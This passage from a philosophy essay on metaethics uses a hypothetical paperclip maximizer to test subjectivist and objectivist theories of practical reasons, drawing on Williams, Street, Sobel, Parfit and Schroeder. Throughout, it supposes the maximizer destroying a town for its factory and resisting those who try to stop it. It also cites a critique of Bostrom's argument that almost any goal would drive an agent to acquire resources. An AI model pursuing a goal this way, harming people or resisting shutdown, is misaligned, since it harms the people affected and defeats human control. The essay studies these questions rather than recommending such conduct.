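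Williams illustrates what the condition rules out with Henry James's story of Owen Wingrave. Owen's family insists that he has a reason to join the army, since his ancestors were soldiers and the family's pride is at stake. Owen hates everything about military life, and deliberating from what he cares about would never lead him to enlist. Williams thinks that a reason must be something an agent could act on, so that it could explain what the agent did. Owen could never act on the reason his family claims he has. On Williams's view, they may call him ungrateful or a disappointment, but they are wrong to say that he has a reason to enlist.

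If the maximizer learns that its next factory will destroy a town, it may well change its plans, because angry survivors could cut off its power. But no deliberation would take it from wanting paperclips to caring about the town for its own sake. If Williams is right, the townspeople's suffering gives the maximizer no reason to stop except through its effect on the number of paperclips.

This removes the competing reasons but doesn't yet show that the maximizer has any reason to continue, because Williams's condition, as stated, is only a necessary one. Reitsma (2026), in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, relays Jonathan Dancy's warning that saying reasons must connect with an agent's motivations is different from saying that reasons come from desires. A defender of the maximizer has to make the second claim.

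Sobel accepts the second claim but thinks Williams's argument for it is a bad one, because some reasons can't motivate the person who has them. In a standard example, friends are waiting in the next room to surprise a man who loves surprises. He has a reason to go in, but learning of it would spoil the surprise and remove the reason. So Sobel bases subjectivism on cases like the ice cream one, where attitudes plausibly ground reasons whether or not all reasons can motivate.

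### Street's constructivism

Sharon Street starts from valuing, or judging that things count as reasons, rather than from motivation, as Williams does. In her view, an agent's judgments about reasons together make up its practical point of view. A claim about the agent's reasons is true when it follows from that point of view and the non-normative facts.

The maximizer takes the fact that an act will produce paperclips to count in favour of the act. Buying a certain load of steel will in fact produce more of them, so from its own point of view the maximizer has a reason to buy the steel. Someone might object that this last step relies on a principle about means and ends that the maximizer could reject. Street answers that the principle is part of what it is to value something. If an agent says it has conclusive reason to make paperclips and knows that this requires steel, but sees no reason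 whatever to get any, then it doesn't really hold the first judgment, as opposed to holding it and being mistaken about its reasons.

In Street's view, very little else follows from valuing as such, and the rest comes from what the particular agent happens to value. This is why she calls her constructivism Humean and rejects Christine Korsgaard's attempt to derive morality from the standpoint of any agent. In *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, Greif (2025) describes the appeal of this view before disputing it. The theory is supposed to make no substantive assumptions about what matters, while still allowing agents to be wrong about what is true for them. A maximizer that thinks it has reason to buy a brittle alloy is wrong in this way, because the judgment doesn't survive once the maximizer takes account of how the alloy behaves.

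Much depends on what "follows from" means. In *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, Schwartz and Velasco (2018) regard Street's explanation as informal and try to improve on it. They offer a semantics for "ought" on which claims about what agents ought to do are true because of those agents' practical commitments. The informal idea is clear enough when applied to a single goal and plain facts about steel, but it is harder to apply when an agent's judgments conflict.

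Street's theory also requires the maximizer to make judgments about reasons, or at least to value things in a way that involves treating some facts as counting in favour of acts. If it merely plans and acts to increase the number of paperclips, it may have no attitudes from which claims about its reasons could follow. Sobel prefers to trace reasons to liking, loving or wanting, which can't be true or false. He isn't tempted by the idea that things are valuable because people *believe* they are. So a maximizer that wanted paperclips but had no views about reasons might have reasons on Sobel's theory and none on Street's.

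Some critics think constructivism defeats itself. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin believed that certain things were wrong whatever anyone thought. Suppose he judges that he has a reason not to torture, and would have it even if his perfectly coherent judgments implied otherwise. If that judgment survives scrutiny in light of his others, then constructivism makes it true for him, although it contradicts constructivism. *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions about Street's article of the same name, gives her reply. She thinks Dworkin's judgment can't survive this scrutiny, because anyone can ask where their values came from, and he has no good explanation of how the long, messy process of evolution led people to truths that don't depend on them.

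A similar question would arise for a maximizer that thought paperclips mattered whether or not it cared about them. It might discover that it had its goal only because a programmer had mistyped a line of code. By Street's reasoning, it should then stop thinking that its goal reflects an independent truth about paperclips, though it could still value them.

### What coherence contributes

On all these theories, the maximizer's reasons come from its caring about paperclips. A less coherent agent with the same goal might forget to order steel or buy the brittle alloy by mistake. Good steel would help it just as much, so it has the same kind of reason to buy some as the maximizer does. A sand-counter as coherent as the maximizer has no reason to buy steel unless steel helps it count. An agent's reasons therefore depend on its goal, and being less coherent mostly makes it worse at acting on them.

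A subjectivist should therefore say that the maximizer has most reason to make paperclips, but that it is misleading to say this is because it is coherent and well informed. Coherence and information rule out errors that might have made what the agent pursues differ from what it has reason to pursue. This is also why a subjectivist can accept everything Raz and Broome say about bootstrapping from mere intentions.

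In his 2005 article *Why Idealize?*, which Jurjako discusses at length, David Enoch challenges those who base reasons on attitudes to explain why they correct the attitudes at all. People check that a thermometer is working because the temperature doesn't depend on what the thermometer shows. If reasons were likewise independent of attitudes, it would make sense to trust the attitudes of someone calm and well informed, since they would be more likely to be right. But if attitudes *make* things reasons, the corrected attitudes have nothing to be right about. Subjectivists then seem to make the corrections only to avoid embarrassing results, such as a reason to drink petrol.

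Derek Parfit raised a related objection. Subjectivists tell people to learn more about the possible outcomes before making an important decision, so that their aims are better informed. Parfit thinks this advice makes sense only if the outcomes have features that give people reasons to want or avoid them, whatever they now want. Jurjako answers that the features may matter because of the person's concerns. A patient can sensibly ask how painful an operation will be because she would mind the pain, without assuming that pain gives everyone a reason to avoid it.

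Sobel answers the general challenge by arguing that correcting an attitude can reveal what the agent really cares about. The gin drinker wanted gin, but she is holding something else. A subjectivist may make only certain corrections, however. Considering only what people would want if they desired what is worth desiring would build the objectivist's answer into the test. Considering only what they want on Tuesdays wouldn't favour any particular object, but it would be arbitrary, because it gets no closer to their own concerns, as accurate information plausibly does. Sobel adds that the procedure must be a good guide to the agent's concerns whether or not the agent agrees that it is, because people can be wrong about how to find out what they care about.

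This answer is convincing for mistakes about the object of a desire, but it is less clear that it covers every change that learning new facts might cause. Reitsma quotes an objection from Donald Hubin, who imagines that vivid awareness of some facts about number theory makes a person want to put pebbles in his navel. The change comes from a quirk of his physiology and has nothing to do with what the facts are about. It would be strange to say that he had a reason to do this all along.

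Reitsma concludes that subjectivists should drop idealisation altogether. The theory requires only two things:

- a person's basic desires, meaning those not derived from further desires, generate reasons, and
- an instrumental principle passes the force of those reasons on to whatever would in fact satisfy the desires.

The drinker then has no reason to drink the petrol in her glass, because she has a basic desire for a gin and tonic and petrol wouldn't satisfy it. We don't need to ask what she would want if she knew more, and asking could give the wrong answer. Thinking about how a waiter might deceive her could frighten her so much that she would never want to drink in a bar again. But she isn't frightened now, and she still has a reason to get a real gin and tonic.

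Reitsma explains why idealisation seemed necessary by separating two questions that people tend to confuse: what it is advisable for someone to do, and how well they have reasoned. A traveller in a hurry takes the short road, with no way of knowing that a flood has blocked it. He has reasoned perfectly, but he would have been better advised to take the long road. The flood and his wish to arrive quickly are enough to explain why, so nobody has to imagine a better-informed traveller.

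Jurjako replies that Reitsma has idealised without noticing. He thinks that calling something advisable means that a rational and better-informed adviser would recommend it. He relies on Michael Smith's distinction between a rational self's advice and its example. Suppose a squash player has just lost so badly that he wants to hit his opponent with his racket. If he were fully rational, he would walk over and shake hands, but in his present state that could end in violence, so his rational self would advise him to leave the court politely. Jurjako argues that reasons depend on the advice, not the example, so the adviser's desires needn't replace those the person has now. He also thinks that any account must leave room for people to be wrong about their reasons, and compares reasons to colours. Lettuce is green because of how it looks to ordinary observers in normal light, and it doesn't change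 colour when someone sees it under a red lamp.

Reitsma seems to have the better argument here. We can describe the long road as what a good adviser would recommend, but the adviser would recommend it because it is faster, and that fact already explains the traveller's reason to take it. Jurjako's point about basic desires is stronger. He sees no reason for a subjectivist to insist that a basic desire keeps its authority if reflecting on it would make the person lose it.

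The maximizer has no false beliefs to correct, so both versions imply the same conclusion about it, but they explain that conclusion differently. On Reitsma's version, the agent's perfect reasoning is relevant to the second question, how well it has reasoned, and is no part of why it has reason to produce paperclips.

### One goal and many

If attitudes ground reasons, the simplest way to find out what an agent has most reason to do is to add them up. Let $w_i$ be how much the agent cares about goal $i$, and $p_i(a)$ how far act $a$ promotes that goal. The agent then has most reason to choose the act with the highest total,

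$$R(a) = \sum_i w_i \, p_i(a).$$

With one goal, the sum is $w\,p(a)$. Doubling $w$ doubles the score of every act and leaves their order unchanged, so how strongly the maximizer wants paperclips makes no difference. Once its attitude to risk is fixed, it has most reason to do whatever makes the most paperclips. "Most reason" adds almost nothing to "some reason", because all its reasons come from the same goal.

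This changes if an agent has two goals, such as making paperclips and counting grains of sand. Suppose a new factory on a beach would produce 1,000 more paperclips but prevent the agent from counting 5,000 grains. By the formula, the agent has most reason to build the factory only if it cares more than five times as much about making a paperclip as about counting a grain. What it has most reason to do now depends on the ratio of the weights, and it isn't obvious what determines them.

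How strongly an agent feels a desire at the time is a poor measure of how weighty a reason it provides. Reitsma gives the example of an exhausted father who longs to go to bed but has a weightier reason to tuck in his toddler first. His craving for sleep may be much stronger at that moment than his desire to tuck in the child, but he could still say without hesitation that the child comes first.

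Expected utility theory offers another answer. If the father's preferences between all the relevant gambles satisfied the axioms, they would determine a utility for every outcome, and those utilities would show how he trades sleep against his daughter's bedtime. But this presupposes that he has already settled all those preferences, and people often deliberate because they haven't. Someone choosing between a career abroad and staying near an ageing parent may not have settled how much of one they would give up for the other. On Street's theory, if a person's judgments conflict and no deeper judgment settles the matter, those judgments may not imply anything about what the person has most reason to do.

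On attitude-dependent theories, the maximizer's attitudes therefore settle nearly every practical question, which is a point in the theories' favour. But the maximizer is also a difficult case for them, because it has no other concern that could give it a reason to hold back.

### The ideally coherent Caligula

Gibbard's best-known example is the ideally coherent Caligula, an agent named after the Roman emperor. He values torturing people above everything else, he has no false beliefs, and his values do not conflict. On Street's theory, he has most reason to torture people. Dworkin and many others think this refutes the theory, since they are more confident that torture is wrong than they could be of any argument about where reasons come from.

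Street accepts the implication and tries to make it easier to believe. *Objectivity and Truth* sets out four replies.

Street begins by pointing out that all of Caligula's beliefs and values would have to be in perfect harmony, and that probably no actual human being meets that condition. A real torturer is likely to have some attachment or other value that counts against what he does, so Street can say that he has reason to stop. People's reaction to the example may come partly from thinking of human sadists. But this doesn't change the verdict on Caligula himself, or on the maximizer, which is coherent by stipulation.

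She next suggests that the verdict would be less shocking if people imagined Caligula fully and in detail, as someone who lacks the usual human needs and to whom things matter only through torture. This reply works better for the maximizer, which few people picture as human to begin with. Its devotion to paperclips seems more alien than perverse, and saying that it has reason to make them sounds merely odd. But people can also imagine Caligula's victims in detail, and that makes it no easier to accept that their pain gives him no reason to stop.

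Street then points out that if Caligula has a reason to torture people, it doesn't follow that anyone else has a reason to torture them, to help him or to approve. Each person's reasons follow from that person's values. People who value kindness can condemn him, and can truly say that they have every reason to hate what he does. This is an important correction, because "there is a reason to torture" sounds like an endorsement, while "torture is what his values favour" doesn't. But Street's critics want to say that Caligula himself is overlooking something that counts against the torture, and her view can't support that claim.

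Finally, people who confronted Caligula would be entitled to stop him, and the town's inhabitants would likewise be entitled to stop the maximizer. Because they care about their homes and their lives, they have most reason to shut down the factory, even though the maximizer has most reason to keep it running. Both can be true, just as two chess players can each have reason to win. Caligula also has reason to resist anyone who tries to stop him, and Street's theory provides no further standpoint from which his reason counts for less than theirs.

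Sobel separates reasons from moral requirements. He agrees with Socrates that attitudes are a poor foundation for morality, so he can say that it would be morally wrong for the maximizer to destroy the town. But if the maximizer's attitudes ground its reasons, the wrongness doesn't by itself give it a reason to stop. Sobel admits that this is counterintuitive, because people normally think that moral requirements hold regardless of what a person wants and also have authority over that person. A subjectivist can't accept both. He thinks some considerations reduce the discomfort, but he still counts it as a real disadvantage of subjectivism.

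### Schroeder on weight and shared reasons

Mark Schroeder tries to avoid this problem while keeping the idea that all reasons depend on desires. In his 2007 book *Slaves of the Passions*, he defends a view he calls hypotheticalism, on which a person has a reason to do something when it helps promote the object of one of their desires. He then looks for acts that would promote the object of any desire. In an artificial example from Sharadin, pressing a certain button immediately achieves one of the presser's goals, so every agent with goals has a reason to press it, whatever those goals are.

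Philosophers have proposed more realistic examples. On a common reading, Kant argued that people with limited strength and knowledge will sometimes need help, whatever they are trying to do, and so have reason to want a world in which people help one another. Others argue that believing what the evidence supports serves almost any goal. Schroeder hopes that moral reasons also depend on having desires but not on which ones, so that even Caligula would have them.

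The examples don't apply equally well to the maximizer. It has an obvious use for true beliefs, but it has a use for helpful neighbours only while it depends on them, and a sufficiently powerful maximizer might not depend on them. Schroeder would need to show that even then the maximizer's goal gives it some reason to spare the town, and that this reason isn't trivially small.

Schroeder's account of weight is meant to deal with the second problem. He rejects the view that a reason is weightier the stronger the desire and the more the act promotes its object, and the formula that multiplies strength of desire by promotion is a version of that view. He thinks that the weight of a reason is the weight it is correct to give it in deliberation, and that further reasons, shared by everyone who deliberates, make that weight correct. A reason could then be heavy for someone whose desires support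 it only slightly.

If Schroeder is right, the fact that the maximizer wants only to make paperclips no longer guarantees that it has most reason to make them. Suppose sparing the town would promote its goal slightly, perhaps because the townspeople would make a few paperclips by hand. This reason to spare the town might still outweigh a reason to build a factory that would make billions.

As a result, the theory loses some of what made attitude-dependent views attractive. Reitsma, following Hubin, notes that people can't dismiss reasons based on their own desires, since they can't say that they don't care about what generates those reasons. But the maximizer could easily dismiss Schroeder's reason to spare the town. It cares about the handful of paperclips at stake, but far less than the weight of the reason would suggest. Schroeder can reply that the maximizer is weighing its reasons badly,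 but it would then be a coherent, well-informed agent that fails to see how much something matters, which is close to what objectivists have said about it all along.

### What counts as promoting a goal

Both Schroeder's hopes and the simple formula rely on the concept of promoting a goal. Sharadin argues that a goal gives no reasons for particular acts until we specify what promotion is. He criticizes Bostrom's argument that almost any goal would give a superintelligent agent an instrumental reason to acquire extreme amounts of physical resources. That argument assumes that acquiring them promotes almost any goal. Sharadin examines two accounts of promotion, one based on probability and the other on fit, and concludes that neither supports the assumption.

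The same gap appears in the maximizer's more ordinary decisions. Suppose that an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved. This definition doesn't specify the baseline to compare the act with. Running an old, slow machine will produce more paperclips than doing nothing but fewer than running a new one. The maximizer therefore has a reason to run the old machine if the baseline is doing nothing, but not if the baseline is running the new one.

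The view also needs an account of what counts as achieving a goal. The maximizer wants there to be as many paperclips as possible. Suppose a shipload of its steel has sunk beyond recovery, so that the highest total once possible is now out of reach. If only that total would count as success, the probability of success is zero whatever the maximizer does. It would then have no reason to make another paperclip, although it could still make a billion. An account based on how closely the world fits the goal could avoid this result, because each extra paperclip would improve the fit. One could also restate the goal as getting the highest total still possible, or count expected paperclips instead of the chance of success. Any of these changes would restore the maximizer's reason to make paperclips, but each depends on a choice about what counts as promoting the goal, and wanting paperclips doesn't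 settle that choice.

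## The view that some goals are worth pursuing and others are not

Objectivists think that reasons come from what an end is like, and that some ends are worth pursuing while others aren't. They would therefore object to the paperclip maximizer's goal itself. A few paperclips are useful for holding papers together, but it is hard to name anything good about the trillionth, which will never be used. If nothing counts in favour of having it, the maximizer has no reason to make it, however much it wants to and however coherent its plans are. An objectivist can add that the maximizer ignores reasons it has, such as the pain it would cause people whose town is in its way.

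### The man who turns on radios

The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on every radio he sees that is off. He doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. The state is only a disposition, and Quinn couldn't see how it gave him even a weak reason to turn on a radio. It might explain his behavior without making it sensible.

Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, add details showing that the man disposed to turn on radios does not merely have a twitch. "Radioman", as they call him, acts intentionally. He will enter a room because he believes there are radios inside, but not if he believes they will explode. He pursues his goal for its own sake and could be perfectly coherent in doing so. If he still has no reason to turn on the next radio, it is unclear why a maximizer with the same kind of disposition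 towards paperclips would have a reason to make the next paperclip.

Quinn relied on intuition here, but Smithies and Weiss offer an argument. They hold that people have a reason to do something only if, on reflection, it would be rational for them to believe that they have one. Radioman can reflect that he doesn't feel like listening, doesn't enjoy flicking switches and isn't helping anyone. He can add only that he keeps turning on radios, which he has to learn by watching himself and which doesn't count in favour of doing it again. So he should conclude that he has no reason. The argument concerns only what is rational given an agent's information, but the maximizer doesn't lack information.

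Quinn's case leaves out feelings as well as good ends, however, and Smithies and Weiss think the missing feelings explain why radioman has no reason to turn on radios. He never feels attracted to the prospect of a radio being on. In their view, desires give people reasons only because they are dispositions to have such feelings, so he doesn't really desire to turn on radios. An "affective zombie", whose inner states move it to act as ours do but which feels nothing, would lack desires too. A maximizer that merely selects whichever act leads to the most paperclips may be such a creature. But if it felt attracted to the prospect of more paperclips, their account would give it some reason to make them. A subjectivist can therefore accept Quinn's verdict by saying that radioman's disposition is the wrong kind of attitude to ground a reason.

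Sobel (2005), in *Pain for Objectivists*, describes T. M. Scanlon's account of desires in which the thought of something keeps coming to mind in a favourable light. Scanlon, whom Quinn influenced, holds that even these desires hardly ever give reasons, because what matters is whether the thing has the good features it seems to have. If radioman came to see a switched-on radio as splendid, his behaviour would make more sense to him, but unless the radio was splendid, he would seem only to have gained an illusion. A subjectivist will answer that chocolate ice cream isn't splendid either, apart from the fact that some people like it. The radio case can't settle the dispute, because it doesn't show whether radioman lacks a feeling or lacks a goal worth having.

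### The Agony Argument

Derek Parfit looked for a reason so obvious that everyone would accept it, and asked whether subjectivists could account for it. In *On What Matters* (2011) he chose the reason to avoid agony. He thinks of agony as having a sensation that one intensely dislikes. People have no reason to dislike the sensation, in his view. They just do, and given that they do, they have a reason to avoid it. His argument runs as follows:

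1. Everyone has a reason now to want to avoid their own future agony, and to try to avoid it if they can.
2. If an attitude-dependent theory is true, people's reasons all depend on what would fulfil their present desires, or the desires they would now have after ideal deliberation.
3. Someone could deliberate ideally and still have no present desire that avoiding future agony would fulfil.
4. So if an attitude-dependent theory is true, this person has no reason to avoid future agony.
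5. So no attitude-dependent theory is true.

Deliberation is ideal here if the person knows the relevant facts and reasons in the right way, for example by imagining outcomes vividly and avoiding wishful thinking. These standards don't require anyone to end up wanting any particular thing. One might still object to (3) that a state isn't agony unless the person in it desperately wants it to stop. Parfit replies that this desire comes with the agony. People can know that they will have this desire later and still not care now.

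Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, explains why agony makes a better example than morality. Objectivists used to argue that everyone has reason to be moral, even people who don't care about it, and many subjectivists denied this. But hardly anyone would deny that people have a reason to avoid being burnt or whipped.

Some readers took the argument to depend on the strange person in (3). Parfit, in *Responses*, a set of replies to critics, says that this person was never the main point. Even if everyone wants to avoid agony, we can still ask whether what agony is like gives them a *reason* to want this. Subjectivists have to say that it doesn't, since on their theory reasons come from desires. Julia Markovits had suggested that subjectivists can justify desires by how well they fit into a coherent web. Parfit answers that coherence can't do for desires what it may do for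 beliefs. When beliefs conflict, they can't all be true, so at least one must be mistaken, but desires conflict when they can't all be fulfilled, which needn't be anyone's mistake. A rescuer who wants to save one person's life and another's sight, and can't do both, has no reason to stop wanting either. And surely the reason to want to avoid agony is what it would be like, not that wanting to avoid it would make one's desires more coherent.

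If the argument works, an agent can be coherent and fully informed about ordinary facts and still fail to see a reason. It doesn't follow that the maximizer is such an agent. Premise (1) concerns a person's own agony, and the maximizer may be unable to feel any. To show that it has a reason to spare the town, an objectivist needs the further premise that agony gives reasons to everyone who could prevent it, whoever would suffer it. This is plausible if the reason comes from what agony is like, because agony is the same whether it is yours or someone else's. But this further premise is much more controversial than (1), and Parfit's argument gets its force from being so hard to deny. Whether such a reason could move the maximizer is a separate question.

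An objectivist also needn't agree with Parfit that the concept of a reason is too basic to explain. Michael Smith, in *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, accepts that people may always have a reason to want to avoid agony, but he favours Judith Thomson's account of reasons. On this account, a reason to believe something is evidence that it is true, and a reason to desire something is evidence that it is desirable. The question about the maximizer is then whether a world full of paperclips is desirable.

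### Counting the desires an agent will have

Sobel agrees that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony but thinks that subjectivists can explain it. Liking and disliking are favourable and unfavourable attitudes, much like desires, and they are the best-informed attitudes anyone has, since nobody knows what a sensation is like better than the person having it. So whoever is in agony has an attitude that gives them a reason to end it. To explain why people have a reason now to avoid agony later, he proposes the Reasons Transfer Principle: if you will later have a reason to get something, you have a reason now to help yourself get it then.

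The person in Parfit's example will have a reason to escape the agony, so they have a reason now to prevent it, whether or not they care now. Sobel denies that this introduces an objective standard of what is worth wanting. The principle has no implications until someone likes or dislikes something for no reason, and then it only gives them reason to serve their own concerns over time. He compares it with the principle that people have reason to take the means to their ends, which subjectivists accept even for people who don't care about it. He would keep the theory even if critics insisted that it shouldn't be called subjectivism.

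According to Shemmer (2019), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Williams, Schroeder and Street all count only present attitudes, so they can't use this reply without changing their theories. Shemmer, who is also a subjectivist, thinks that Sobel's defence of the principle is circular. The principle serves the agent's concerns only if future concerns already count as ones to serve now, which is the point in dispute. The fact that they will be your concerns doesn't settle it. Your birthday in ten years will be your birthday, but that is no reason to celebrate it today. Similarly, if you knew that you would one day lose your intellectual interests and care only about getting rich, it is doubtful that you would have to start saving now for that person's sake.

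Past desires cause further trouble. A child's desire to drive a fire engine at fifty doesn't give the fifty-year-old a reason to drive one. Sobel points out that his principle avoids implying that it does if only desires about the present moment give reasons in the first place. Shemmer objects that most desires, including a wish to go dancing tonight, aren't about the present moment. The restriction would also have an odd implication for the maximizer if it expects someone to scrap it next week. It wants there to be paperclips next year, but by then it won't exist to want them, so there would be no future reason to transfer. It would therefore have no reason to build a factory that could run without it, although its goal seems to recommend building one.

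Thomas Nagel asked in 1970 whether we can require people to heed their future selves, even if they don't care about those selves, without also requiring them to heed other people. Sobel answers that an agent exists over time, so its later concerns belong to it, while other people's concerns don't. If that is right, subjectivists can explain the reason to avoid one's own agony without implying that the maximizer has any reason to spare the town. An objectivist who wants to use Parfit's argument against the maximizer therefore has to reject Sobel's answer.

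### All or none

Parfit's All or None Argument bears more directly on paperclips, because he concludes from it that no desire ever gives anyone a reason. Behrends (2016), in *Normative Source and Extensional Adequacy*, quotes it in full. In outline:

1. If desires give reasons, all that matters is whether an act would fulfil the desires for ends that someone now has after ideal deliberation. It makes no difference what those desires are for.
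2. So either all such desires give reasons or none of them do.
3. If they all did, someone could have decisive reason to cause themselves agony for its own sake, or to waste their life.
4. Nobody could have decisive reasons of this kind.
5. So no desire gives anyone a reason.

To support (3), Parfit describes someone who wants to be in agony at some future time. They want it for its own sake, not because they expect pleasure from it or think they deserve it, and the agony would frustrate none of their other present desires. If (5) is true, the maximizer's desire for paperclips adds nothing to its reasons to make them. It has a reason to make them only if they are worth having.

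Street would reject (4). She discusses Gibbard's coherent anorexic, who, unlike real people with anorexia, has no illusions about what she is doing. Street thinks we might end up telling this person to go ahead after long talks with her, as we might tell a climber who knowingly risks death for a moment on the summit of K2. Behrends replies that we can give up on persuading someone without agreeing that they have most reason to go on. The comparison is also uneven, because the climber might survive and would have achieved something difficult. Anyone who accepts Street's reply must also accept the verdict about agony, at least when the person's present attitudes are all that count.

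*Beyond Objectivism and Subjectivism* rejects (2) as a false dilemma, arguing that only some desires give reasons. Suppose Mary wants to run a marathon and Clyde wants to climb a mountain, each for its own sake. Each seems to have a reason to pursue their own goal that the other lacks. An objectivist can't easily explain this by saying that only one activity is good, or that both are. But wanting a lifetime of agony gives a person no reason to pursue it.

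Most people would probably hold this view, but a subjectivist who accepts it gives up much of the theory. Behrends argues that a subjectivist can't disqualify a desire because of what it is for, since the theory was supposed to let people's concerns decide what matters. Calling the desire for agony defective relies on a standard that doesn't come from desire. We then have to use that standard to decide whether filling the world with paperclips is more like running a marathon or seeking agony. A hobbyist who wanted to make a million paperclips in a shed would probably seem to most people like Mary. The maximizer's goal differs from the hobbyist's mainly because it has no limit and no other goals compete with it.

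Behrends keeps (2), with some repairs, and rejects (3). He thinks that every desire of the relevant kind can give some reason, but that some reasons don't depend on desire and can outweigh those that do. His evidence is a variation on Street's example in which the woman must choose between two equally bad deaths, only one of which would give her the figure she wants. Her preference would seem to decide the choice, so it must give her some reason. When she could live instead, the value of what she would lose by dying outweighs that reason.

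On this hybrid theory, the maximizer has some reason to make paperclips but may be far from having most reason to. The simple formula, which multiplies how much the agent cares ($w$) by how far an act promotes its goal ($p(a)$), needs a second term, $V(a)$, for the balance of the reasons that don't depend on its attitudes:

$$R(a) = w\,p(a) + V(a).$$

Doubling $w$ can now change the verdict. If the factory would add $\Delta p$ to the goal and $L$ is the loss from destroying the town, the maximizer has most reason to build only if $w\,\Delta p > L$. With a strong enough desire or a big enough factory, it could have most reason to destroy any town. A hybrid theorist who wants to rule this out needs a limit on how much mere wanting can contribute, however strong the desire and however many paperclips are at stake. Behrends says that we should reject any theory of weight on which the desire for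 agony prevails, since the intuitions that count against subjectivism also count against such a theory. This sets a requirement for the limit but doesn't explain why there is one.

Parfit's rejection of all desire-based reasons is also hard to defend. Parfit and Scanlon say that a person's reason to choose one flavour over another comes from enjoyment. Sobel asks what enjoyment is. If it involves wanting the experience one is having, then the reason depends on desire after all. If it is just a certain kind of feeling, like pins and needles, then someone could have it and not care for it, and it is no longer obvious that they have a reason to seek it. Parfit's own account of agony leads to the same difficulty. Sobel notes that Parfit grounds reasons in likings and dislikings that people have for no reason, so Parfit can't object in general that an attitude nobody has reason to have can't give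 reasons. Conclusion (5) therefore looks too strong. The hybrid theory is easier to defend, and it is still incompatible with the argument from coherence's conclusion that the maximizer has reason to pursue its goal.

### Indifference to future Tuesdays

The desire for agony is so extreme that it may be hard to imagine clearly. Parfit describes a milder case, which Bostrom borrows to separate intelligence from rationality. A hedonist minds what is happening to him on a Tuesday in the normal way, but he never cares in advance about pains or pleasures that will come on a Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. He doesn't believe that Tuesday's pain will hurt less, or that Tuesdays are special in any other way. He knows that he will dread and hate the operation when Tuesday comes, but this doesn't change his preference. Parfit thinks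 the preference is plainly irrational.

The hedonist and the maximizer both have all the ordinary facts, and both draw a distinction that seems pointless, the hedonist between Tuesdays and other days and the maximizer between paperclips and everything else. As Sobel reports, Michael Smith has argued that a subjectivist can criticise the hedonist because this distinction is arbitrary and the hedonist's desires would be more coherent and unified without it. Parfit replies that a distinction is arbitrary only if it corresponds to nothing that matters. To call the hedonist's distinction arbitrary, we have to assume that a pain's being less intense is a reason to mind it less, and that its falling on a Tuesday is not. These are judgments about which features of pains give reasons. Broome's Humean faced the same problem in saying which differences between outcomes a consistent agent may care about.

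Street defends at least one version of the hedonist. In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Richard Chappell sets out the two readings of the case Street distinguishes and adds a third.

On one of Street's readings, the man's preferences change at midnight. All week he plans to put the pain on Tuesday, and on Tuesday he wishes he hadn't and tries to undo the plan. His earlier and later selves are in conflict, almost as if a different agent took over his body once a week. This makes the example confusing, because the earlier self may seem more cruel than irrational.

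On Street's other reading, he is indifferent to Tuesday pain on Tuesdays as well. She calls this agent Indy and supposes that a peculiar evolutionary history makes him detached from his pain every Tuesday, rather as a Buddhist monk might stay calm while walking on hot coals. He feels the sensation, but it doesn't trouble him, either then or when he looks ahead or back. If we imagine Indy in detail, it seems quite sensible of him to have his operation on a Tuesday.

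Chappell objects that Indy just prefers pain at times when he won't suffer from it, and doesn't care about Tuesdays as such. This is an ordinary preference in someone with an unusual constitution. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he would one day notice that pain had stopped bothering him and infer that it was Tuesday. To test the original idea, we need a man whose psychology is the same every day and who cares less about a future pain just because he believes it will fall on a Tuesday.

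Chappell then offers a choice designed to tell the two apart:

- On Tuesday, a machine will give the man the complete experience of intense suffering. If necessary, it will make him believe that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself from the pain.
- On Wednesday, the machine will give him moderate suffering.

A man who is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays would choose intense suffering on a Tuesday over milder suffering on a Wednesday. If Street's Indy would choose the Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and Street has defended a different kind of person. If he would choose the Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

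The intuition that the man is irrational survives this test. It may even be stronger, since nobody can now suppose that the pain won't really be so bad. But the machine works by ensuring that the man will intensely dislike what happens to him. That dislike is an attitude of his own, and a subjectivist can use Sobel's transfer principle to say that it gives the man a reason now to choose Wednesday. If we remove the dislike to block this explanation, then on Parfit's own account of agony we also remove the agony, and the case becomes like Indy's again. So the case is a much clearer objection to theories like Street's, on which only present attitudes count, than to attitude-dependent theories in general.

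The case of the hedonist who disregards his future Tuesdays also gives less support than one might expect to the claim that the maximizer is irrational. The hedonist has to live through those Tuesdays, and he will hate them. The maximizer's preference for paperclips over staples may be just as pointless, but the maximizer never suffers for it or wishes it had chosen differently. Much of what seems irrational in the hedonist is that he harms himself. An objectivist has to argue that pointlessness is enough by itself to make a preference irrational, and the radio case is better evidence for that.

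### The normative lottery

Even people who find the verdicts about agony and radios convincing have to explain how they know. Street uses "ideally coherent eccentric" for an imagined agent who has bizarre values but is fully coherent and makes no factual errors. Examples include the ideally coherent Caligula, the maximizer and Rawls's man who counts blades of grass. If there are reasons that hold whatever anyone cares about, most of these agents must be badly wrong about them. But each could be as confident as we are and find its own values just as obvious, so anyone who believes in such reasons needs to explain why we would be the ones who are right about them.

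One reason for doubt is where human values came from. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, illustrate this kind of doubt with a story inspired by Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you discover that someone once gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have grounds for holding it, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true.

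Street (2006), in *A Darwinian dilemma for realist theories of value*, argues that evolution puts objectivists in a similar position. Ancestors who avoided injury and cared for their children left more descendants, and they would have done so whether or not there was any independent reason to do either. Objectivists can say that natural selection had nothing to do with the independent truths about reasons, but then it would be a remarkable coincidence if selection had led people to them. Or they can say that selection favoured ancestors who grasped those truths. Street thinks this is bad science, since the effects of such attitudes on survival are enough to explain why they spread. Subjectivists avoid the problem, because on their theory a different evolutionary history would have given people different reasons along with different values.

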